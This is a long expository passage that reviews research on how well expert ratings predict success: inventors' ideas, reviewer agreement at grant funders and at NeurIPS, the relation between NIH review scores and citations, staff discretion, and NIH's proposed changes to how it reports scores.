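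In 1994–2001 both models fell behind the analysts, who predicted 81.1% of outcomes correctly, compared with 72.0% for the bootstrap model and 66.2% for the outcome model. This isn't clear evidence of better human judgment, because the analysts had become much stricter, which raises accuracy when most ideas fail. Åstebro and Koehler also don't say how many of the 40 successes each model identified. A model that approved more ideas could have lower accuracy and still rank them better.

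Both models are additive, but the program's senior analyst described in interviews a process that began with a fatal-flaw rule. An idea with a critical flaw got a D or an E, and only ideas with few or no such flaws went on to something like adding up the ratings. Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics*, turned this into a rule that counts good and bad ratings separately. Suppose one idea has 15 A ratings and six Cs, while another has nine As and no Cs. If an A adds one point and a C subtracts one, both score nine. A rule that requires enough good ratings and few bad ones can reject the first idea and approve the second.

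This counting rule reproduced 91.8% of the analysts' correct forecasts, so it describes their judgment well. But the additive bootstrap model matched 90% of their verdicts, and the two percentages measure slightly different things, so we can't tell from them which rule the analysts used. The counting rule also correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes for ideas from a later period. Like the analysts' own accuracy rate, that is lower than the score from rejecting every idea in either of Åstebro and Koehler's samples.

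### Whether the analysts were overconfident

The analysts never stated probabilities, so Åstebro and Koehler used the bootstrap model's output, a number between 0 and 1, as the analysts' forecast for each idea in the first sample. They sorted the ideas into seven bands by forecast and compared the forecasts in each band with the share of its ideas that reached the market. The forecasts were too high in every band (over-prediction). They were also over-extreme, meaning closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence justified, so the actual success rate rose much more slowly from band to band than the forecasts did.

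Åstebro and Koehler had predicted both errors from the idea of case-based judgment, which holds that people judge a case by its own features and give too little weight to facts about the whole class of cases, such as how predictable they are and how often they succeed. Giving too little weight to the success rate is called base-rate neglect. The program's analysts, for example, had a library of thousands of past reviews but used it to find a few ideas that resembled the new one.

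To measure the neglect, Åstebro and Koehler used random support theory, which treats a judged probability as a balance of evidence:

P(success) = support for success ÷ (support for success + support for failure).

Both kinds of support vary randomly from case to case. The parameter β measures the judge's overall lean towards success or failure, and when successes are rare, good calibration requires a strongly negative β. The fitted value was −0.36, but it should have been −2.63. Two other parameters measure how well the evidence separates successes from failures (0.81) and how widely the support varies (1.28). The second is larger than the first, which in this model indicates that the forecasts were too extreme.

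The analysts took some account of the type of idea they were judging. Åstebro and Koehler separated 201 ideas with especially uncertain demand or development from the other 358. Only 3.7% of the uncertain ideas reached the market, compared with 14.7% of the rest. (The paper prints 0.37 for the first figure, but only 0.037 is consistent with 60 successes in total.) For the uncertain ideas, β fell from −0.05 to −2.18, so the analysts had clearly marked them down, but good calibration would have required a β of −6.92.

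This analysis has a serious problem. The bootstrap model estimates the chance that an analyst would give an idea an A, B or C, not the chance that the analyst thought the idea had of reaching the market. Its average output is 26% because the analysts approved 26% of the ideas, and since 11% succeeded, it was bound to look too optimistic. But a C was only a recommendation to go ahead on a small scale, which an analyst could sensibly make for an idea with a 20% chance. The extreme values have a similar explanation, as the model's output is close to 0 or 1 whenever the analyst's verdict is easy to guess from the ratings. Before the program saw any figures, its senior analyst also said it expected "less than 10%" of ideas to be commercially successful, so the senior analyst doesn't seem to have ignored the base rate.

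So the evidence that these analysts neglected base rates is weaker than Åstebro and Koehler suggest. It is much clearer that inventors couldn't tell their chances from the grades. An A, B or C didn't mean that an idea would probably reach the market, since 70% of the ideas with those grades did not.

Åstebro and Koehler recommend correcting the experts' forecasts by using the share of past ideas with the same grade that succeeded. When applied to their second sample, from 1994–2001, the 1989–93 shares predict 33 successes, reasonably close to the actual 40. But the Brier score of these forecasts is 0.080, no better than the 0.079 from giving every idea the earlier base rate of 11%. (In the first sample, using the grades improves the score from 0.096 to 0.071.) This result is fragile, because the lack of improvement is due to two A ideas that failed after each received a forecast of 71%. Still,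 past success rates only work as forecasts for as long as the experts keep using their grades in the same way.

### Whether the advice changed the outcomes

The program gave its forecasts to the inventors themselves, so a negative forecast could have come true by discouraging them. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, found that only 29% of inventors kept spending money after being advised to stop, although 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent more than pessimists after this advice, as did people who had already spent a lot, so those who continued didn't necessarily have better ideas.

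The extreme assumption that no idea reached the market unless its inventor kept spending money gives an upper limit on this effect. In the 1989–93 sample, inventors kept spending on 29% of the 411 ideas with a D or an E, or about 119 ideas. The 15 successes would be 13% of those, still far below the 30% for ideas with an A, B or C, so the good results for that sample hold even under this assumption. In the 1994–2001 sample, the same calculation gives 26 successes among about 113 ideas, or 23%. That is above the 18% for approved ideas, so the modest results for that sample do not hold. The true effect must be smaller than this limit, because some inventors probably got to market without further spending and some of those with good grades also gave up.

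Åstebro and Koehler rely on a 2004 statistical test by Åstebro and Chen, who estimated how much a grade changed an idea's chances, holding its expected quality constant. They concluded that inventors' efforts mostly followed the quality of their ideas and that the advice itself had only a small effect. This is reassuring if their quality index captured most of what the analysts saw in an idea. If it missed something important, the estimate could be too high or too low. Withholding the grade from some inventors at random would have been a cleaner test, but that is hard to do when they have paid for it.

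Among ideas that reached the market, the median financial return was 26% for those graded A or B, −13% for those graded C and −29% for the few graded D. Discouragement can't easily explain this pattern because all these inventors went ahead, but a good report may have helped some of them raise money or find partners.

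## How far grant reviewers agree, and what disagreement does to novel proposals

The analysts at the Inventor's Assistance Program settled on a single grade for each idea. Grant agencies usually average separate scores from each reviewer, and researchers can use those separate scores to measure how much the reviewers disagree.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, describe how the NIH reviews grant applications. Each application goes to a panel of about twenty scientists, called a study section. Before the meeting, two to five members with relevant expertise read it closely, write a critique and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) on its significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment. They also give it an overall impact score, which is a separate judgment rather than the sum of the other five. The whole panel then discusses the application,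 starting with these reviewers' evaluations, and the reviewers can change their scores afterwards. Every panel member then gives an overall score. The agency averages these scores, rounds the result to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten, so an average of 2.34 becomes a priority score of 23. It funds applications mostly in order of score until the money runs out. Tartari and Kolympiris, in *Peer review for science funding*, note that some other funders rely on written reviews alone, and that others ask for a short outline before the full proposal.

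The final NIH score averages about twenty scores, but these aren't independent because most panel members are reacting to the same discussion, started by the same few people. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, warn that scores can converge after a discussion because members defer to authority or to the first opinion they hear. This raises agreement without adding information. Good studies of agreement therefore use scores that reviewers gave independently, or compare scores from separate panels that reviewed the same application.

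### Why disagreement limits prediction

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different reviewers give the same application the same rating. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between applications. If it is 0.2, the scores of two randomly chosen reviewers of the same application have a correlation of 0.2.

Reliability sets an upper limit on predictive validity. Suppose a panel's score is S = T + E. T is the average score that the application would get from an unlimited number of reviewers, and E is the error that comes from asking only a few of them. The reliability R is the variance of T divided by the variance of S. Because E depends only on which reviewers the application happened to get, it has no relation to the outcome, and only T can predict anything. This gives

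validity = √R × (correlation between T and the outcome).

No correlation can be higher than 1, so validity can't be higher than √R.

Averaging more reviewers raises this limit because their errors partly cancel. If one reviewer has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k independent reviewers:

R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.2, three reviewers reach 0.6 ÷ 1.4 = 0.43 and ten reach 2 ÷ 2.8 = 0.71.

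| Reviewers | Reliability of their average | Highest possible validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

A single-reviewer reliability of 0.2 is realistic. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. The reliability of one review ranged from 0.18 at the Foundation Dam, a health charity, to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. Applications had 3.5 to 4.7 reviews on average, depending on the funder, and averaging the scores raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues cite similar single-reviewer values from other countries, with 0.17 to 0.37 for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund.

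Even so, scores with a reliability of 0.50 could have a validity of up to 0.71, so disagreement alone can't explain a validity of 0.1 or 0.2. Most of the shortfall must come from range restriction, poor measures of success, or mistaken opinions that reviewers share. Adding reviewers would not fix any of these. At r = 0.2, going from three reviewers to ten multiplies validity by 1.29, which would raise a panel's validity from 0.20 to 0.26.

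Teaching reviewers to use the scale in the same way would probably help even less. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted the scores for how strict or lenient each reviewer was overall, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%, because the reviewers mostly disagreed about particular applications.

### When a second panel judges the same work

The most direct test of reliability is to have new reviewers judge the same proposals. Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon (1981) did this with 150 proposals that the NSF had already reviewed. The new reviews would have reversed roughly a quarter of the funding decisions. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites the study as evidence that reviewers of the same proposal can differ more than the proposals themselves do.

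Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported an even worse result in 2018. They recreated the NIH review process with experienced reviewers and real applications, and found that the ratings from 43 reviewers showed no agreement about the quality of 25 applications. They concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

However, all 25 projects had eventually won NIH funding, some after revision, so they were probably similar in quality. Such range restriction lowers reliability as well as validity, even if reviewers are just as careful. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest average disagreement between reviewers but also the lowest reliability, because its scores covered the narrowest range. The result from Pier and colleagues is therefore good evidence that reviewers can't reliably rank strong applications against each other,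 but much weaker evidence that they can't tell strong applications from poor ones.

This distinction may also explain an apparent exception. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among reviewers of a large European Union grant scheme. Like Hesselberg and colleagues in their main analysis, they measured how far each proposal's scores lay from their average. Reviewers who give almost every proposal a similar high score agree very well by that measure, but their scores are of little use for ranking.

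NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran larger tests in 2014 and 2021. Each time, the organisers sent about 10% of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment and report it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

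| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected from random choices | about 38% | 35.1% |
| Chance that the other committee rejected an accepted paper | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

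The 2021 column counts 118 papers as rejected by both committees because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

In both years, a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. If the 2021 committees had chosen at random, they would have replaced 77%. The disagreement surprised many researchers, but a correlation of 0.55 implies about that much. If two committees' scores are jointly normal with that correlation and each accepts its top 23%, they will agree on about half of their choices.

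The two committees' choices overlap less when selection is stricter. In 2021 they picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. This matters for grants because NIH institutes typically fund only 10% to 20% of applications. At a 10% funding rate, two panels whose scores correlate at 0.55 would agree on only about 36% of their awards. People who favor drawing lots among borderline proposals often cite such figures.

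The committees agreed much more often about rejections than about acceptances. If one committee rejected a paper in 2021, the other had an 85% chance of rejecting it too. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a similar pattern in grant applications, where pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer ones but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Much of this difference would appear even if decisions were random, so it doesn't show that reviewers recognise weak work more reliably than strong work. If two committees each accepted 23% of papers at random, each would reject 77% of the papers the other rejected but accept only 23% of the papers the other accepted.

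Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a review score is personal opinion. They modeled each score as the sum of a part shared by all the paper's reviewers (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper (1.27). With leniency removed, personal opinion accounted for half of the variance, which implies a reliability of 0.50.

They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees. But 0.50 is the reliability of a single reviewer, and each paper had at least three. The Spearman–Brown formula gives an expected correlation of 0.75 between the average scores of two sets of three such reviewers. A correlation of 0.55 implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29, the same as at the Norwegian Cancer Society. One possible reason for the mismatch is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the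 papers, which would make their scores more alike than independent scores.

Researchers who submitted papers in 2021 could rank their own work to some extent, but they were badly calibrated. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 26% of papers. Authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected had rated the accepted one higher about two-thirds of the time. Co-authors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time, so even people who know the work well can disagree about its quality.

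### Review scores and later citations

Committees can agree and still choose the wrong papers, so Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations each 2014 submission had received after seven years. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate.

Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Cortes and Lawrence could trace 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among those the correlation was 0.22. The most cited of these had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

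Accepted papers span a narrower range of scores than rejected ones, and this range restriction explains part of the difference. If scores and citations have the same linear relation across all submissions and the conference accepts the top quarter by score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.29 across all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers. The actual correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is below the implied 0.15 by slightly less than two standard errors, allowing for the uncertainty in both correlations. The evidence that reviewers judge strong papers less accurately than weak ones is therefore modest, and the 584 missing papers make it harder to interpret.

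Two other ratings predicted the citations of accepted papers better. Reviewers answered yes or no to whether a paper might have a major impact, and their average answer correlated with citations at 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated with citations at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use.

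These results come from finished papers, and predicting the impact of a proposal is probably harder. A conference reviewer can check a proof or an experiment that already exists, but a grant reviewer has to forecast whether the work will succeed, as Tartari and Kolympiris point out.

### Disagreement between different kinds of expert

Hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected the specialists to agree more. They suggest that specialists notice more of the questions on which informed people differ, although the funders may also have sent the specialists the most complex applications.

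Some of this disagreement could be useful. Suppose a project's quality depends equally on the soundness of its method and the importance of its question, which are unrelated. A statistician scores only the method, a physician scores only the importance, and both judge perfectly. Their scores are uncorrelated, but averaging them ranks the projects perfectly. The √R limit assumes that reviewers are interchangeable, so it doesn't apply here.

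The same is true to a lesser degree of ordinary panels. If each reviewer has validity v and any two reviewers correlate at r, the validity of the average of k reviewers is

v√k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1)r).

If three reviewers each have a validity of 0.3, their average score has a validity of 0.44 when their scores correlate at 0.2, but 0.37 when they correlate at 0.5. When individual reviewers are equally good, the panel that disagrees more produces the better average. Choosing reviewers who think alike, or pressing them to agree, can therefore raise reliability but lower validity.

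But a funder can't tell from scores alone whether its reviewers disagree because they know different things or because they are guessing. The benefit also depends on every proposal getting the same mix of expertise. If one proposal goes to two statisticians and another to two physicians, their ranking depends partly on the assignment. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that much disagreement is legitimate, but for this reason they still consider it a problem when a different set of reviewers would probably reverse the decision.

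### How averages treat novel and contested proposals

An average score doesn't show how much reviewers disagreed. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals on the NIH scale, where lower is better. Proposal A gets a 3 from everyone. Proposal B gets 1, 1, 1, 6 and 7, for an average of 3.2. An agency that ranks by average score puts A first, although three reviewers thought B exceptional. Critics of ranking by average argue that it favours safe projects, because radical ideas are more likely than incremental ones to divide reviewers.

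Carson and colleagues tested whether scientists would choose differently. In their main experiment, 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants each ranked four sets of four projects for funding. The titles and abstracts came from real grants, but Carson's team invented the thirty review scores attached to each project and assigned them at random. On average, participants accepted a mean score 0.1 points worse in return for an increase of 1 in the variance of the scores. At that rate, Proposal B's variance of about 7.4 would be worth 0.7 points, enough to put it ahead of A.

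The preference for projects that reviewers disagreed about was weak compared with the preference for a good average score. Improving a project's average by one standard deviation made participants 18 percentage points more likely to choose it, while increasing the variance by one standard deviation made them 1.8 points more likely. Scientists cared more about variance when a project was close to their own research. In a second experiment with 250 other scientists, those who had to cut a project from their list tended to drop one with more disagreement. Applying the preferences from the main experiment to four sets of review scores would have changed about 5% of funding decisions, and applying only the closest specialists' preferences would have changed 10%.

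All of this evidence is about what scientists want to fund, not whether contested projects turn out better. Only about 9% of the scientists contacted took part.

Boudreau and colleagues studied novelty directly, in a real competition for research ideas on endocrine disease at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 researchers from the school, and each researcher scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Differences between the proposals explained 26% of the variation in the 2,130 scores. With 150 proposals, chance alone would explain about 7%, so the reliability of a single score was roughly 0.2, similar to that in Norway.

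In the experiment, Boudreau and colleagues measured a reviewer's distance from a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's publications. Reviewers closest to the topic gave scores 0.86 points lower than those furthest away, after adjustment for the proposal and the reviewer's general strictness. Because the assignment was random, differences in proposal quality can't explain this. The researchers think specialists see more of a proposal's flaws. The effect was gradual and similar for junior and senior reviewers, so the researchers saw no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests.

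A proposal can therefore lose points just because its reviewers know the subject well. Ranking the proposals by the closest specialist's score instead of the group average would have moved them by 32 places on average. Much of that movement must be noise, however, because a single score varies more by chance than an average of about 14.

Closeness may have a different effect when reviewers know who the applicants are. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study of NIH committees by Danielle Li, who found that applications citing committee members were more likely to win funding.

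Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. In their main analysis, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, some additional novelty raised the score.

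This result is much less secure than the one about closeness, because nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random. The penalty became clear only after adjusting for the topic, the applicant's record and the format of the proposal. Without those controls it was 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20. The 689 scores came from only around 50 proposals, with about 14 scores each, and the controls included a separate variable for each keyword. With so many controls and so few proposals, the size of the estimate could easily depend on the particular sample. Boudreau and colleagues point out that adding further controls generally made the penalty larger. They also accept that highly novel projects may have worse prospects on average, in which case lower scores would be correct.

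Other studies have found similar results. Tartari and Kolympiris describe a study of a Swiss funding programme in which scientists with a history of novel research were more likely to apply but less likely to get funded. They also cite field experiments in which reviewers made more conservative choices after sharing information with each other.

In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, scores for the most novel fifth of proposals were no more spread out than scores for the rest, but they were lower on average. If this is typical, favoring proposals that divide reviewers would do little for novel ones, and a funder that wanted more of them would have to reward novelty itself.

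*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined the same 227 biomedical applications as Gallo and colleagues and found no association between the spread of an application's scores and the citations its publications later received. But all of these applications had won funding, so the sample left out contested proposals that were rejected because of their average scores.

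## Whether grant review scores predict research output

Reviewers can disagree about individual proposals and still, on average, give better scores to the projects that produce more. In the largest test of this, published in 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed 137,215 standard research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and related patents. They left out rejected applications because a lack of money would itself have reduced output.

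### What the scores added to an applicant's record

A panel could appear to predict well just by favouring established scientists at famous universities, but an agency could do that much more cheaply by counting applicants' past papers. Li and Agha therefore tested whether scores still predicted output among applicants with similar records. They started with the raw relationship between score and output, then added controls in steps. The table shows how much less a grant produced, on average, if its percentile score was one standard deviation (10.17 points) worse.

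| Controls | Fewer citations | Fewer publications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Review panel, year and NIH institute | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| + applicant's earlier publications and their citations | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| + degrees and years of experience | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| + earlier NIH grants | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| + rank of institution, gender and ethnicity | 14.8% | 7.3% |

The figures come from Poisson regressions, which model counts and assume that each extra point of score changes the expected count by a fixed percentage. With all the controls, the coefficient for citations is −0.0158 per point, so a score 10.17 points worse goes with 14.8% fewer citations (1 − exp(−0.0158 × 10.17)).

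Comparing grants from the same panel and year removes differences between fields and gives every grant the same time to collect citations. Within those groups, applicants' publication records accounted for about a quarter of the relationship between scores and citations, and the other controls changed almost nothing. Most of the scores' predictive power therefore came from information that Li and Agha's measures of the applicant's record did not capture.

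Some of the remaining 14.8% may be due to differences in funding. The NIH cut the budgets of weakly scored projects more, and the main analysis does not control for award size.

The scores were best at predicting exceptional work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1% of their year, compared with 16.0% fewer among the top 5%. Grants with percentile scores near zero, the best possible, produced about 0.05 more of these top 0.1% papers than grants near the 10th percentile. That is one extra paper for every 20 grants, which doubles the average. The difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles was 0.0004.

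Percentiles exaggerate this contrast somewhat. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, the 1st and 10th percentiles are 1.04 standard deviations apart, while the 20th and 30th are 0.32 apart. But this threefold difference in distance can't explain a more than hundredfold difference in output.

NIH grants with better scores produced slightly more low-impact papers, meaning those in the less cited half. This is the opposite of what Cortes and Lawrence found at NeurIPS, where reviewers seemed better at recognising poor papers than good ones. However, the NIH result covers only funded grants, so it excludes most of the weak proposals.

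### Why the same scores sort strong proposals badly

Fang and colleagues reanalysed Li and Agha's data and reached a much less favourable conclusion about the scores. They kept the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH rarely funds anything worse, and tested how well scores separated grants with above-median citations from the rest. The AUC was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores explained 0.78% of the variance in citations, a correlation of about 0.09. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 334 (17%) produced no citations.

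These results don't contradict Li and Agha's. In the reanalysis, each one-point improvement in percentile score was associated with 9.6 more citations on average, so a grant at the 5th percentile would be expected to get 96 more than a grant at the 15th. But citations varied widely between grants, with a median of 116, a mean of 291 and a standard deviation of 574 in the full sample. A difference of 96 is only a sixth of the standard deviation, so the score is of very little help in predicting which of two particular grants will do better.

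The same difference is large for an agency that funds thousands of grants. Funding 1,000 grants around the 5th percentile instead of 1,000 around the 15th would yield about 96,000 more citations, and chance would rarely hide a difference that large. Review scores are therefore useful for managing a portfolio, even though they can barely show which of two individual projects is better.

Fang and colleagues conclude that scores have no predictive value between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, partly because they found no significant differences between grants at neighbouring percentiles. Each percentile contains about 4,900 grants, so the difference between two neighbours has a standard error of about 12 citations. A true difference of 9.6 citations would usually not be statistically significant. Li and Agha's fitted curves show research output falling as scores worsen through the 50th percentile,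 most steeply among the best-scored grants.

Fang and colleagues calculate that if the NIH could fund only half of these grants and chose by score, a grant from the more cited half would have a 58% chance of funding. This makes the scores look slightly better than they were, since an AUC of 0.54 implies a chance of about 53%. Rounding may explain the difference, because whole-number scores make it hard to split the sample exactly in half.

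The AUC of 0.54 probably understates how well panels can predict productivity within their own fields. Fang and colleagues counted a grant as productive if it had at least 128 citations, regardless of its field or whether its papers had been collecting citations for five years or thirty. Citation counts vary with field and age, and panels were not trying to predict that variation.

Range restriction may hide about half of the panels' ability to predict citations, but the full-range figure would still be low. Using the formula for selecting the top fifth, a correlation of 0.09 among these grants implies about 0.19 across all applications, and the AUC rises from 0.54 to roughly 0.59. The calculation assumes that the same relationship holds among applications the NIH rejected, which is hard to check.

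Smaller studies have given mixed results. Fang and colleagues cite two that found no correlation between scores and productivity, one of just over 400 renewal grants at one NIH institute and the other of 1,492 grants at the heart, lung and blood institute. If the true correlation is 0.09, a study of 400 grants would fail to detect it more than half the time, so the first result is only weak evidence that scores don't predict productivity. The second result is stronger evidence because a study of that size would detect the correlation about nine times in ten.

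By contrast, Gallo and colleagues found a moderate correlation between scores and time-adjusted citations in their 227 funded projects. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* also found that better average scores went with more citations in the same 227 projects, after adjusting for field and year. Clancy's literature review, *What does peer review know?*, reports that several studies find that scores predict later impact. Overall, the evidence favours a real but weak relationship.

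### Whether citations are a fair test

Lindner and Nakamura reject all such studies as tests of peer review. Besides the objections to citations described earlier, they quote Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, as saying that citations reflect a source's usefulness and not its quality. They also say that scientists who need citations run many small exploratory studies, publish the striking results and leave out the failures. They worry that agencies would reward more of this if they judged their panels by citations.

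Random noise in citations can weaken their relationship with scores but can't create one. If citations correlate 0.5 with quality, as in the earlier example, the estimated full-range correlation of 0.19 between scores and citations would correspond to about 0.37 between scores and quality. The objection therefore weakens Fang and colleagues' case against review more than Li and Agha's case for it.

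This reply fails if reviewers and later authors both favour fashionable topics. Patents offer a partial check because private firms, which have commercial reasons for using research, hold most of the patents that cite NIH-funded papers. Li and Agha found that a score one standard deviation worse went with about 14% fewer patents, whether they counted patents that acknowledged the grant or patents that cited its papers. Fashion could influence firms too, but it seems less likely to explain the whole result. None of these measures shows whether the findings were true or improved anyone's health.

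### When administrators overrule the reviewers

Review scores that predict output only weakly may still predict it better than the judgment of agency staff. NIH staff can fund a proposal ahead of others with better scores, so researchers can compare their choices with the panels'. Ginther and Heggeness (2020) made this comparison in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* for 14,276 applicants to an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1996 and 2008. Only about a tenth of them applied in rounds where the NIH institute awarding the fellowship funded applications strictly in order of score.

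Ginther and Heggeness counted the fellowships awarded in each funding round and worked out who would have received them by score alone. Staff had "skipped" some applicants with good enough scores and "reached" for others with worse ones. The researchers then matched applicants on characteristics such as field, degree and prior training, and tracked who won NIH research grants at least four years later. Reached applicants were 5.1 percentage points less likely to win one than skipped applicants, even though only the reached applicants had received the fellowship. Ginther and Heggeness conclude that peer review identifies future scientists better than staff discretion does.

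The size of that gap is doubtful because it doesn't fit their other comparisons. Reached applicants were 5.0 points less likely to win a later grant than applicants funded in order of score, and skipped applicants were 5.1 points less likely. Going by those figures, reached and skipped applicants did about equally well. Matched comparisons needn't agree exactly, because each uses a different set of people, but this discrepancy is as large as the gap. Even a tie would favour the panels, though, because the fellowship seems to have helped those who got it.

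Skipped applicants may also have done well for reasons unrelated to the panel's foresight. One institute told applicants that it considered their other research support. If staff passed over people who already had other funding, those people would tend to succeed without the fellowship. The measure of success was winning NIH grants, which depends on other panels that may share the first panel's preferences. Staff also had to serve their institute's research priorities, so they may not have been trying to pick future grant winners.

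Staff seem to have chosen well among the grants that reviewers scored poorly. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's sample had percentile scores worse than 50, and within this group, grants with worse scores received more citations, presumably because staff needed a stronger case to fund them. This finding and the fellowship result can both hold if staff are good at making a few exceptions but worse at routinely reordering the list. The results may also differ because fellowship panels judge beginners, who are hard for anyone to assess.

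Better records would help settle this. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined six NIH institutes and found that their written justifications for funding applications out of score order often appeared not to meet the department's requirements. Without a stated reason for each exception, nobody can later check which kinds of reasons led to good choices.

At ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, programme directors can also overrule reviewers. Ginther and Heggeness cite Goldstein and Kearney (2018) as evidence that programme directors use their discretion to direct money towards an agency's mission. That finding does not show whether the projects they choose turn out better than those the reviewers preferred.

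### The NIH moves away from numerical scores

The NIH has recently given its staff more of this discretion. About half of its institutes used to set a payline, a score that normally guaranteed funding. Institutes stopped relying on paylines with the January 2026 funding round, as NIH (2025) announced. They still consider scores, along with the written reviews, the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of funding.

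Most NIH panels now discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of the usual half, because of a backlog and a record number of applications, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). The middle third are not discussed but can still win funding.

NIH is considering a larger change. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), released in August, proposes to report only three categories: "most competitive" for the top 25% of scores, "competitive" for the next 25%, and "not discussed" for the rest. Panels would still score applications, but applicants, NIH staff and institute leaders would not see the final scores or percentiles. The request describes scores as having "imperfect discriminative ability". Comments closed on 13 October 2026. In early November, *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based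 on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a member of NIH panels, still described the change as a proposal.

Nora Volkow, director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, said at a webinar that stimulus money had once let her institute fund applications just beyond its usual cut-off, and that these did no worse than the ones it would have funded anyway (NIH, 2026). She concluded that an application's review score "is not predictive of success".

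Her evidence doesn't support that conclusion. If the two groups' scores differed by five percentile points on average, Li and Agha's estimate implies that the weaker group would receive about 8% fewer citations. The institute would have needed roughly ten thousand grants in each group to detect that difference reliably. A comparison near a cut-off would usually show no difference even if there were a weak but real relationship between scores and output.

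Jon Lorsch, the NIH's deputy director for extramural research, made a stronger point at the same event. Three reviewers who all give a 3 and three who give 1, 3 and 6 can lead to the same final score, although the second group clearly disagrees more. This is a good reason to read the reviews as well as the average, but it doesn't justify withholding the average, because a category covering a quarter of all applications contains even less information.

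DrugMonkey puts the NIH's recent success rate at about 13%, down from about 20%. If the NIH funded the best-scoring 13% of applications, their average percentile would be about 6.5. If staff instead chose the same number from the top 25% without regard to score, the average would be about 12.5. At the rate Li and Agha found within panels and years, that six-point difference corresponds to about 12% fewer citations. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because staff could make up some of it by using the written critiques, the reviewers' ratings on individual criteria, and their own judgment.

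Critics have focused on accountability. Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026) warns that applicants would find it harder to judge how close they came to being funded, and that decisions could appear more open to political influence. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) has also asked the NIH to keep reporting scores. AIBS has an interest in the matter because it runs peer reviews for other funders, but its staff also produced the study of 227 projects that found scores informative.

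### Drawing lots among similar proposals

Fang and colleagues see the same weakness in the scores but suggest a different remedy. Reviewers would identify the top 20% of applications, and the agency would choose among these at random or according to its priorities. Choosing at random would make this a partial lottery, since reviewers would still exclude most proposals. Supporters argue that it would save reviewers the effort of drawing distinctions they can't draw reliably. It would also stop personal connections or a dislike of unusual ideas from deciding close cases, which can still happen when agency staff choose.

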